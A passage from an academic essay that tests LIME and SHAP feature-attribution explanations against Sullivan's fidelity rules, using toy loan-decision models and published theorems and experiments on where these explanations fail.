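| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| MAP | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| ELIMINATION | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of Iₑ |
| PROB | P(rule(x)) > t for every input x |

Here b is the black-box model and e is the surrogate. X is the applicant's full set of features, Iₑ is the set of features the explanation marks as irrelevant, and t is a threshold. PROB is a way of relaxing either of the other two tests, not a separate test.

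### Matching the model on every input

MAP resembles the fidelity tests researchers already run, but requires perfect agreement. Sullivan's main reservation is that MAP does not test which features the explanation picks out. Users want the reasons for a decision, and a surrogate can reach the same decisions for different reasons.

This can happen with the AND rule, under which the bank refuses applicants with both high debt and low income. In the earlier worked example, LIME's surrogate agrees with the bank's model on all four combinations of high or low debt and income if outputs above 0.5 count as refusals. The surrogate therefore passes MAP on those inputs, even though it adds up separate contributions and the bank's model doesn't.

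The bank could then discard its model and use the surrogate. Rudin and Fleisher make this point about perfectly faithful surrogates. So if MAP covers every input, a post hoc explanation can pass only when it is unnecessary, which makes this version of MAP a poor test of whether such explanations are any good.

A global rule also seems wrong for methods that explain one decision at a time. Even the ideal gas law would fail such a rule, because it is inaccurate at high pressure. Luo and Chua argue more generally that checking an idealization can justify it only within some range of conditions, and that the check should include finding the limits of that range.

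The natural repair to MAP is to require agreement only near the applicant, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) does when it defines fidelity, but this local version can be too easy to satisfy. If the bank refused someone by a wide margin, it would also refuse every similar applicant, so a surrogate that uses no features and refuses everybody would match it perfectly throughout the neighbourhood.

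For SHAP, it isn't clear which inputs a local rule should cover. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, contrary to popular belief, Shapley values don't approximate the model near the applicant. SHAP's surrogate matches the model at the applicant and at the baseline by construction, so testing it there is pointless. One could instead test it on mixtures of the two, where it gets the AND rule wrong. This test is fair if people use the scores to predict the effect of a change, but less fair if they only want to compare the applicant with the baseline.

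### Removing what the explanation marks as irrelevant

ELIMINATION is closer to Strevens's procedure because it tests the features. We replace any subset of the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant with the baseline applicant's values, then run the bank's model again. If the decision changes for any subset, the explanation has marked a relevant feature as irrelevant. ELIMINATION also rules out the surrogate that refuses everybody, provided that the baseline applicant would get a loan, because that surrogate marks every feature as irrelevant and replacing all of them reverses the decision.

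However, an explanation that lists every feature as relevant passes the rule automatically, because there is nothing to remove. SHAP gives every feature a score, and if none of the scores is exactly zero, its explanation passes whatever the scores are. Sullivan says that passing an entailment test would in theory uncover the minimum set of difference-makers, but ELIMINATION alone can't guarantee a minimum.

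It therefore needs a partner, which could require that each listed feature be necessary. Writing Rₑ for the features the explanation lists as relevant, the partner rule is

b(X − Iₑ − {i}) ≠ b(X) for every feature i in Rₑ

If we remove everything irrelevant and then remove one listed feature as well, the decision must change. An explanation of the AND refusal that lists debt and income passes both rules, but if it also lists postcode, it fails the partner rule. Under the OR rule, where either problem is enough for a refusal, listing both debt and income fails because the bank would still refuse the applicant if one of them were removed. Listing only debt passes. Strevens's procedure gives the same result and has the same drawback, since the applicant doesn't learn that their income alone was also enough for a refusal.

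To apply either rule to a chart of scores, someone must choose a cutoff below which a feature counts as irrelevant. This choice can matter a great deal. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labels features by how they act in a single prediction and treats effects below a cutoff as irrelevant. Oh trained models on data from known functions and checked whether the labels matched those computed from the functions. With a cutoff of a tenth of the output's standard deviation, 95% matched, but with a cutoff of a hundredth, only 60–70% did. A trained model often has small accidental effects that the original function lacks, and with a very low cutoff, these are counted as real.

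### A refusal because two records disagree

ELIMINATION requires the decision to stay the same no matter which subset of the irrelevant features is removed. Checking every subset is sometimes the only part of the rule that reveals a mistake.

Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants whose stated employment disagrees with their tax record. Each entry is 1 for "employed" or 0 for "not employed". One applicant claims to have a job, but the tax record shows none, so the application is (1, 0) and the model refuses it. Changing either entry alone would reverse the decision, so both are difference-makers on Lewis's and Woodward's definitions.

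SHAP can also compare this applicant with the opposite case, (0, 1), a person who claims to have no job but whose tax record shows one. The model refuses that person too. Switching employment from this baseline value to the applicant's makes the records agree, and the output drops from 1 to 0. Switching the tax record then brings it back to 1. Employment therefore contributes −1 if it is switched first and +1 if it is switched second, and the same is true of the tax record, so both Shapley values are 0.

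LIME has a similar problem if a switched-off entry takes the opposite value. Let p again be the probability that a feature is on in the weighted sample. When employment is on, the model refuses only if the tax record is on too, which has probability p. When employment is off, the model refuses only if the tax record is off, which has probability 1 − p. The coefficient for employment is the difference,

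p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and the tax record gets the same coefficient. With no locality, p is 0.5 and both coefficients are 0. At p = 0.9, both are 0.8, so a narrow neighbourhood recovers what a wide one misses.

| Entries replaced | Application | Model | SHAP surrogate | LIME, no locality | LIME, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Employment | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
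| Tax record | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Both | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.62 |

SHAP's explanation marks both entries as irrelevant. If we tested it by removing them together, the application would become (0, 1), the bank would still refuse it, and the explanation would pass. But removing only one of them leads to approval, so the explanation fails the rule as Sullivan states it. Under the OR rule, removing high debt or low income alone leaves the refusal in place, and only removing both reveals that they mattered. A proper test must therefore try every combination of the supposedly irrelevant features, which is about a million combinations for twenty features.

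The zeros depend on an unusual baseline, and a defender of SHAP could object that nobody would explain a refusal by comparing it with another refusal. Other baselines give non-zero scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), employment gets 1 and the tax record gets 0. With (1, 1), the scores are reversed. Averaging over all four combinations gives each entry 1/4. But the problem is not limited to this example, because *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes a related failure in a neural network that gives a large output when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, gave the same scores when both features were on as when both were off.

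Oh's method avoids the cancellation by separating two effects. The *standalone* effect is what happens when we put one of the applicant's values into the baseline application, and the *in-context* effect is what happens when we remove that value from the applicant's own application. For employment, with (0, 1) as the baseline, the standalone effect is −1 and the in-context effect is +1. Oh labels such a feature "reversed" because the other features reverse its effect. A reader who sees this label knows that employment mattered and that its effect depended on something else in the application.

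### What it means to remove a feature

The mismatch case also shows that the result of ELIMINATION depends on the replacement values. With (0, 0) as the baseline, SHAP's explanation lists employment and marks the tax record as irrelevant. If we test it with the same baseline, the explanation passes because replacing the tax record's 0 with a 0 changes nothing. It also passes the partner rule, since replacing employment as well leads to approval. But the applicant would have got the loan if the tax record had shown a job, and the test misses this because it uses the same baseline as the explanation.

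Sarpong and Commey warn that a baseline of zero, the default in many programs, is often a bad choice. Zero is a very low income, not a missing one, so a bank that "removes" income by setting it to zero is asking what would happen if the applicant earned nothing. If the bank set income to the average, it would be asking a different question, and *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) finds that explanations vary with such choices.

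The choice of how to remove a feature can determine which explanation method scores best. Sullivan knew of no experimental test of ELIMINATION, but researchers do run *deletion tests*, which remove features in order of their supposed importance and measure how fast the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that for a linear model, the best order depends on how one removes a feature. Suppose a model computes 2*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. If removal means setting a feature to zero, *b* matters more, because removing it lowers the output by 10, while removing *a* lowers it by 2. If removal means adding random noise of the same size to either feature, *a* matters more because its weight is larger. Attribution methods that multiply weights by values therefore score best when features are set to zero, and methods that report weights alone score best when noise is added.

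The strictest solution is to try every possible value of the removed features. ELIMINATION and its partner then identify exactly the minimal sufficient sets. For the mismatch refusal, the only such set contains both entries. Trying every value removes the dependence on a baseline, but it also includes combinations that no real applicant could have. A less strict option is to test an explanation with several realistic baselines that the method did not use. This seems better for a bank, provided it reports which baselines it chose.

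### How often is often enough?

Perfect agreement may be too strict a requirement, so PROB requires only that a rule hold with a probability above some threshold. It isn't obvious what this probability refers to, because once the surrogate exists, it either matches the model for a given applicant or doesn't. It could be the share of applicants whose explanations pass. It could also be how often the decision for one applicant stays the same when we replace the supposedly irrelevant features with random values.

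A high overall pass rate can hide a pattern in the failures. If explanations pass for 80% of customers, the other 20% might be a random selection or all the self-employed ones. Sullivan's formula avoids this problem if we read "for every input" literally, because then each applicant's own probability must exceed the threshold. In the mismatch case, suppose an explanation lists only employment and we choose the tax record at random, with both values equally likely. The applicant is still refused half the time, so any threshold of 0.5 or more rules the explanation out. If the explanation lists both entries, the probability of refusal is 1.

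Sullivan thinks even 0.8 may be too low for the strong entailment that minimalism requires. But a threshold means little unless we know how common each decision is. If a bank approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 90% of the time but gets every refusal wrong. This surrogate would pass MAP relaxed to a threshold of 0.8. A bank that explains refusals should measure agreement on refusals, and the threshold should at least exceed the agreement that a surrogate using no features could achieve.

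Beyond that, the right threshold depends on the purpose. Luo and Chua make the same point about idealizations in physics, where what counts as "close enough" varies with the goal but isn't arbitrary. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. Both facts depend on what people and stick figures are like rather than on taste.

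Sullivan allows that PROB could suit debugging, but a user may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. Suppose each explanation has an 80% chance of being right, and a developer reads ten of them to find out whether a model relies on email headers. If the errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least six are right, so the developer can go by the majority. Someone who gets a refusal letter, however, sees only one explanation, and a bank that sends 1,000 such letters would give about 200 people the wrong reason. The developer loses this advantage if the errors are systematic, because ten explanations with the same fault are no better than one.

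### Putting the interactions back

Sullivan accepts the ideal gas law partly because physicists can add back what it leaves out, using the virial equation, and see the corrections shrink. LIME and SHAP leave out interactions between features, so we could test them the same way, by adding terms to the surrogate for pairs of features, then for groups of three and so on, and checking whether the added terms are small. Sullivan doesn't include this test among the rules, but it follows from the comparison.

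Luo and Chua's account suggests that even a partial version would have some value. For them, it can be enough to show that an idealized model is close to a *more* realistic one, and a surrogate with pair terms is more realistic than a plain sum.

Bordt and von Luxburg provide a series of the right kind. Their *n-Shapley values* assign scores to single features and to groups of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, and when n reaches the total number of features they reproduce the model's output exactly as a sum of separate terms. Higher orders differ from lower ones only if the model contains interactions that the lower orders can't express. The full series for four two-feature models looks like this:

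| Model | First feature alone | Second feature alone | Pair term | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point for each problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| AND rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| OR rule | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Mismatch rule, baseline (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 and 0 |

The first model passes because its explanation omits nothing. A model with terms of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 would also pass for most purposes, since a plain sum would be off by at most 0.02. The AND rule fails completely because its pair term accounts for the whole refusal.

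The last column follows from the others. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, a Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so each score is the feature's own term plus half the pair term. The ideal gas law instead drops the interactions, so when they matter, it gives the wrong pressure and physicists notice. Because SHAP redistributes the interactions among the features, its total is always right for the applicant, and the user can't tell from the final scores whether the interactions are large.

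Pair terms alone don't show how a model combines its features either. Oh compares an OR rule when both conditions hold with an AND rule when only one does. If each condition holds for half the population, the pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases. But either feature is enough in the first case, while in the second, one feature is useless without the other. Oh's labels can distinguish these cases because they also use the standalone and in-context effects. On four real data sets, 45–57% of pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels, so features with similar scores often have different roles.

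The way the features combine determines which of them are difference-makers, as the contrast between AND and OR has already shown. The AND rule's failure therefore matters here, though a defender of SHAP might object that the combination made no difference to the refusal, since the applicant would also have been refused under OR or a suitable sum.

With gases, the corrections shrink as the pressure falls. For LIME, a smaller neighbourhood can play the same role if the output is a smooth score. Suppose small changes in debt and income, d and i, change a risk score by

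0.3d + 0.2i + 0.4di

If both changes equal 1, the separate terms add up to 0.5 and the interaction adds another 0.4. If both equal 0.1, the separate terms add up to 0.05 and the interaction adds only 0.004. A plain sum is therefore a good idealization of this score close enough to the applicant. SHAP could benefit in the same way from a baseline close to the applicant.

A yes-or-no decision with on-off features has no such safe region. LIME's pair term for the AND rule is 1 at any kernel width, because a surrogate with that term fits the model exactly however we weight the variants. Physics has comparable cases. Luo and Chua mention that the energy of a curved spacetime doesn't smoothly approach that of a flat one as the cosmological constant goes to zero, so this way of justifying the simpler model fails there too.

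Interactions among three or more features may matter even when the pair terms are small. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study a model that checks whether an odd number of three yes-or-no features are on. If all combinations are equally common, one or two features give no information about the output, but all three together determine it. Some interaction measures correctly give every pair a score of zero. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each a score of 1/4 or −1/4, although no pair has its own effect. An analyst who stopped at pairs would either conclude that there were no interactions or report pairwise interactions that don't exist.

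Models like this also appear outside proofs. Bordt and von Luxburg applied their series to a random forest that predicts incomes, and found that it relied on interactions among very large groups of features. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses an artificial test function in which most of the signal lies in the higher-order terms. The virial series is useful because its later terms shrink quickly at low pressure, but the higher-order terms of a trained model are not guaranteed to do so.

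The full series also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes the Shapley residual, a single measure of how far a model departs from a sum, but notes that calculating it exactly takes a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many features. To reduce the work, Oh finds the twelve features with the strongest interactions and checks only the 66 pairs among them. This works better for finding failures than for ruling them out, because one large pair term shows that a plain sum misrepresents the decision, but the larger groups remain unchecked even if all 66 terms are small.

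## How LIME and SHAP perform against the tests

Few researchers have applied Sullivan's rules as written, so the evidence comes mostly from tests that resemble them and from proofs about what the scores can show. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners and found that 23.5% either did not check whether their explanations were faithful to the model or assumed they were. The most common check, which 44.1% used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This comparison can lead users to reject a faithful explanation, because a model may have learned something no expert would endorse. An expert on religion would have rejected LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier, which listed words from email headers, even though it described the classifier correctly.

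### Agreement with the black-box model

Sullivan reports that in accuracy tests the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black-box model, and that LIME often scored lower. These results come from a comparison by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019). Their method, MUSE, summarizes a whole classifier as a short set of if-then rules. They tried it on several kinds of model and report most fully on a five-layer neural network that diagnoses depression, using the records of about 33,000 people. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom an explanation gave the same label as the network.

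Lakkaraju and colleagues didn't test SHAP, and they tested LIME only in a modified form. To make the comparison with MUSE fair, they replaced each of LIME's local linear models with a set of if-then rules. They then measured how well the resulting collection, LIME-DS, reproduced the network's labels across the data set. Because LIME-DS is a global surrogate assembled from local ones, their result doesn't show how well a LIME surrogate matches the network near the person whose diagnosis it explains.

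The number itself is also uncertain. According to the paper's text, MUSE reached about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, and the other methods needed at least twenty to do as well. The figure of 85% appears in the text as a threshold for tuning, so Sullivan may have read the number off the graphs. Agreement depended on how long the rules were, so no single percentage describes LIME-DS, let alone LIME. Sullivan's conclusion that the methods fail MAP still holds, but for the simpler reason that a plain sum cannot reproduce most models on every input.

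Garreau and von Luxburg show that a LIME surrogate can miss the model's output even at the input it explains. Their example model computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. A linear surrogate fitted to the raw numbers could match this model exactly, but LIME sorts the numbers into bins, which loses so much detail that its surrogate usually gives a different output at that input. In 100 repeated runs, the error clustered around a value other than zero.

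LIME can choose the right features even when its fidelity is low in this way. In the same experiment, it identified x₁ and x₂ as the only two that mattered. SHAP's exact match for the applicant, by contrast, is no evidence that its scores are right.

### Removing features

Several standard tests come close to ELIMINATION, although Sullivan knew of none that captures it. They differ in what they remove.

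Deletion tests remove the top-ranked features first. Insertion tests start from the baseline, add the top-ranked features first, and score an explanation higher the faster the output rises. Both focus on the features that the explanation marks as important, whereas ELIMINATION concerns the other features.

ERASER, a benchmark for text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020, comes closer. It uses two measures. *Sufficiency* is how far the model's output drops when only the words listed in the explanation remain, so a low number is good. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output drops when only the listed words are removed, so a high number is good. Measuring sufficiency involves removing all the supposedly irrelevant features together, which is the largest removal ELIMINATION requires, but it requires all the smaller ones too.

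We can see the difference when we apply both measures to the loan rules. The mismatch rule refuses applicants whose stated employment doesn't match their tax record.

| Rule | Explanation lists | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | ELIMINATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Debt and income | 0 | 1 | Passes |
| AND | Debt only | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| OR | Debt only | 0 | 0 | Passes |
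| Mismatch, baseline (0, 1) | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Fails |

In the second row, the explanation omits income but still gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, because removing high debt is enough to reverse an AND refusal. In the third row, a correct minimal explanation gets a comprehensiveness score of zero, because the applicant's low income keeps the refusal in place. In the last row, an explanation that lists nothing gets a perfect sufficiency score, because replacing both records together happens to preserve the refusal. Sullivan's remark is therefore nearly right. A test of one part of ELIMINATION has existed since 2020, but it doesn't check every subset.

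All these tests can mislead because the model may never have seen inputs like the altered ones. If we gray out half a photograph, the model may fail even if the missing half was irrelevant. Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this in 2019 by retraining. In every image, they replaced the pixels that an explanation ranked highest with a uniform color. They then trained a new model on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Several popular gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP.

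Retraining is further from ELIMINATION than the other tests, because it examines a different model. Suppose again that a model uses only feature A, and that feature B is an exact copy of A in the data. If we remove A and retrain, the new model will use B and lose no accuracy. A will then look unimportant, although the original model depended on it completely. The test measures what information the data contain, which is closer to the model-world question than to the model-model question.

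SHAP did well in the deletion test by Chen and colleagues but did worse than LENS on sufficiency. The two results are compatible because a feature ranking can be better at showing which features change the output than at showing which set of features guarantees it.

### Irrelevant features that outscore relevant ones

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that SHAP's scores can be badly wrong about which features matter, even when they are computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that an irrelevant feature, one that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, can outscore a relevant one.

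*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a small example that can be adapted to loans. Suppose a bank's model sets interest rates at 6% for students, 7% for non-students with high debt, and 3% for non-students with low debt. If all four combinations of student status and debt level are equally common, the average rate is 5.5%. A student with high debt would pay the same 6% with low debt, so the only minimal sufficient set is {student}.

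We now calculate the SHAP scores with all customers as the baseline. If we add student status first, the expected rate rises from 5.5% to 6%. If we add high debt first, it rises to 6.5%, and adding student status then brings it down to 6%. Student status therefore contributes +0.5 percentage points in one order and −0.5 in the other, so its score is zero. SHAP attributes the whole half point above the average to debt, even though debt made no difference to what this customer pays.

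LIME can produce the same error. Let p again be the probability that a feature is on in the weighted sample, and suppose that a feature takes the opposite value when it is off. The coefficient is then 3 − 4p for student status and 4(1 − p) for high debt.

| Method | Score for student status | Score for high debt |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all customers as baseline | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, baseline a non-student with low debt | 1 | 2 |
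| SHAP, baseline a non-student with high debt | −1 | 0 |
| LIME, no locality (p = 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| LIME, p = 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, p = 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

For a small change, the correct answer is −1 for student status and 0 for debt, because losing student status would raise this customer's rate by one point and losing the debt would not change it. SHAP gives that answer if the baseline customer differs only in not being a student, and LIME approaches it as the neighbourhood shrinks. With the more usual settings, they rank debt above student status.

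Attributing some of the rate to debt can be defended on the version of Woodward's test that lets us change the background first, because debt would matter if the customer were not a student. But no definition of difference-making supports the zero for student status, since being a student is enough on its own to fix the rate at 6%.

The proof in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) covers yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* adds examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output has no jumps as the inputs change, so the problem is not limited to small tables. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often trained models are among them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research. The examples also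 assume that every combination of feature values is possible, which may not be true of real data.

The same researchers have proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), the value of having only the features in S present. The new v(S) is 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't, whereas SHAP uses the model's average output. Under this rule, student status gets 1 and debt gets 0. The two records in the mismatch case get 1/2 each, where SHAP could give both zero. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

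*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws of SHAP scores solely to the old choice of v(S). That is right about the false zeros, but SHAP's inability to distinguish AND from OR comes from averaging over feature orders. Under AND, debt and income guarantee the refusal only together, while under OR either is enough. Under both rules, debt completes the guarantee in half of the orders and income in the other half, so even the corrected scores are 1/2 for each feature.

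*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* also compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on eleven data sets and five kinds of classifier. It uses 50 predictions from each tabular data set and 20 from a set of handwritten digits. The paper scores the overlap between the two feature rankings from 0 to 1, giving most of the weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a data set of iris flowers and about 0.7 for a small logic problem, but only 0.3–0.4 for a census data set and 0 for the digits.

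The paper concludes that the two programs' results have essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the flowers and the logic problem, though some overlap is easy to get with so few features to rank. For the larger problems, the low figures suggest that SHAP's top features are often not those that do most to guarantee a prediction. This evidence is limited because nuSHAP checked guarantees only against the cases SHAP had sampled, so a set of features that fixed the prediction in all of those cases might not fix it in others.

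### When SHAP does no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a different kind of proof. It concerns what someone who sees only the scores can infer about the model's behavior near one input. An applicant might ask whether more income would raise or lower the chance of approval, and a hospital might ask whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

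The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if it has the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

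An example with a single feature shows the reason for the result. Suppose two banks calculate risk from debt alone, the baseline customer has no debt, and the applicant owes 20,000. Both models put the risk at 0.2 for no debt and 0.6 for a debt of 20,000, so SHAP gives debt a score of 0.4 at both banks. At the first bank, risk rises steadily with debt, while at the second it rises to 0.8 at a debt of 10,000 and then falls. Paying off a little debt would therefore lower the applicant's risk at the first bank but raise it at the second, and the SHAP score doesn't show which will happen.

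Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, however many features there are. Whatever rule a reader uses to interpret the score, some pair of models will defeat it. In statistical terms,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling out one that is absent, each taken for the least favorable model. Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

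The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values, so the proof doesn't cover on-off features. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Most importantly, the model must come from a family flexible enough that its behaviour can change away from the applicant while staying the same nearby. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and for linear models the scores do reveal the behaviour. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a bank's trained model may behave much better.

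Two further results suggest that the problem is not confined to the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues took models of the form axⁿ − x, drew a from a normal distribution, and showed that for suitable baselines the score's sign contradicts the local trend at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They then took 20 inputs and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the model's output changed. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

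On tabular data, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better than guessing. No method did well on images. The tests used a version of LIME that sampled raw numbers close to the input, so the good results don't apply to the usual version, which uses bins and on/off features. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, whereas LIME normally scores whole patches, so the bad results may not apply to normal use either.

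People do use SHAP for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be true. Changing the feature and running the model again is a more direct test. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of real reactions to any of ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

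SHAP is designed to explain how the applicant's output came to differ from the baseline's, and for that purpose the score of 0.4 is correct at both banks. The score becomes misleading when a bank offers it as evidence of what a small change would do.

### When LIME loses a feature

LIME has a weakness of its own in that its explanations depend on the kernel width, even when the model is linear. In their experiment with 10x₁ − 10x₂, Garreau and von Luxburg first set the width to 1 and ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 variants each. The coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, and close to zero for the eight features the model ignores. LIME found the right features with the right signs, but it made x₁ look almost three times as important as x₂, although the model gives them equal weight. When they reduced the width to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation.

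Because LIME groups feature values into bins, it can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that matters at every level. Suppose a model lowers the risk by the same amount for every extra thousand of income, and the applicant's income falls in the bin from 30,000 to 40,000. LIME's coefficient compares variants inside the bin with variants outside it. Incomes inside the bin might average 35,000, and at one particular kernel width, the weighted average of the lower and higher incomes outside it is also 35,000. The two groups then have the same average risk, so income gets a coefficient of zero.

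This clearly fails the minimalist standard, because the zero marks a difference-maker as irrelevant. The failure occurs only at or near certain widths, but those widths depend on where the applicant's value lies in its bin. A width that works for one applicant can therefore hide a relevant feature in another's explanation, with no sign there that this has happened.

Garreau and von Luxburg assume a linear model, variants drawn from a bell curve, no limit on the length of the explanation, and weights based on distances between the raw numbers. LIME's standard software, however, measures distance by counting bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyzes that version and again finds that each coefficient is proportional to the model's weight for the feature. It also uses the theory to explain artifacts that appear when LIME explains a decision tree. Both papers leave open how LIME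 behaves on a large neural network, though Garreau and von Luxburg reasonably expect a method that can fail on a linear model to do worse on more complicated ones.

### Repeated runs and small changes

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same application can give different scores. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for linear models, this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of variants. In their 20 runs of 1,000 variants each on a 13-feature linear model of house prices, the coefficients stayed close to their predicted values. If the same rule holds beyond linear models, scores based on 200 variants, as in one 2026 evaluation, vary almost nine times as widely as scores based on the 15,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used. SHAP scores also vary between runs when they are estimated from sampled sets of features, but not when they are computed exactly.

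Some coefficients changed sign when Amoukou and Brunel halved the kernel width. More variants won't fix an explanation that depends on this setting.

Two nearly identical applicants might also get very different explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, a review by Galinkin (2022), reports a 2018 finding by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that methods based on perturbing the input, including LIME and SHAP, gave less consistent explanations after small changes than gradient-based methods did. Sullivan also cites work by Ghorbani and colleagues on sensitivity to small changes, but they tested gradient-based methods and some others designed for neural networks, so their result is weak evidence about LIME or SHAP. A developer can also build a model so that its LIME or SHAP explanations hide the feature the model relies on.

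Explanations of similar inputs should sometimes differ. Suppose a bank approves loans below 50,000 and, with collateral, loans above 100,000, but refuses anything in between. For someone who asked for 74,000, the smallest change that would get approval is to ask for less. For someone who asked for 76,000, it is to ask for more, so good advice has to reverse between the two amounts. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change smoothly with the input, including SHAP, can fail to give the right advice near such a reversal. Stability therefore counts in an explanation's favor only where the model itself treats the two inputs alike.

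### Cases with a known answer

The fairest way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose difference-makers we already know. The best-known example is a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and therefore knew that it relied on snow. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

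A developer could act on that answer, but the test was easy because one feature settled nearly every decision and hardly depended on the others. In a more systematic test in the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used models that people can read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using no more than ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models had used. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows theoretically that LIME's explanations for images make sense when the model is linear or a simple shape detector.

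Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*. They generated data from a random quadratic function of two variables and from a simulation of an electric steel furnace, so they could calculate the output's true sensitivity to each input. They then trained models on the data and compared the explanations with the true sensitivities. A perfect match scored 1, and random data scored about 0.55. Gradient-based methods scored well if the model had learned the process well, but LIME and SHAP failed to capture the sensitivities even for the quadratic function with no added noise.

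This comparison put SHAP at a disadvantage. Before scoring, Kantz and colleagues multiplied every method's numbers by the feature values. For a linear model, a SHAP score is already the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so multiplying again distorts it. They acknowledge that their measure partly favors methods designed to report sensitivities. The answers they treated as correct also describe the furnace, so an explanation could lose points for accurately describing a model that had learned the furnace badly.

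LIME and SHAP have more trouble with correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that feature-by-feature scores can fail on extremely simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. This complements the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which requires flexible models. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. A grouped explanation of an AND refusal could give one score to debt and income together, which is closer to how the bank's model works.

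Many of the failures therefore come from particular uses of the methods. SHAP predicts the effect of small changes badly because it compares the applicant with a baseline that may be far away. A developer interested in small changes can use a local method or query the model directly. Noise from too few variants can be reduced by generating more, which takes longer. LIME's loss of features is only partly due to how it is used, since a better width would restore them but the method gives the user no way to recognize a bad one.

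Other failures come from the methods themselves, and more computing power wouldn't fix them. When the baseline customer has neither problem, SHAP gives the same scores to a refusal that requires both problems (AND) and a refusal that requires only one of them (OR). LIME and SHAP also both give each feature a single number. This works for snow in the husky case because snow acts almost alone, but it works poorly where the effect of one feature depends on another. The scores don't show which situation the user is in, so someone has to go back to the model to find out. In the husky case, this takes a minute. The user can paint out the snow and run the classifier again to see whether it still classifies the image as a wolf.

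## What readers take the explanation to say

A developer can rerun the classifier on the husky photograph, but an applicant who has received a refusal letter usually can't rerun the model that assessed them. They have only the chart, so what they learn depends on how they read it.

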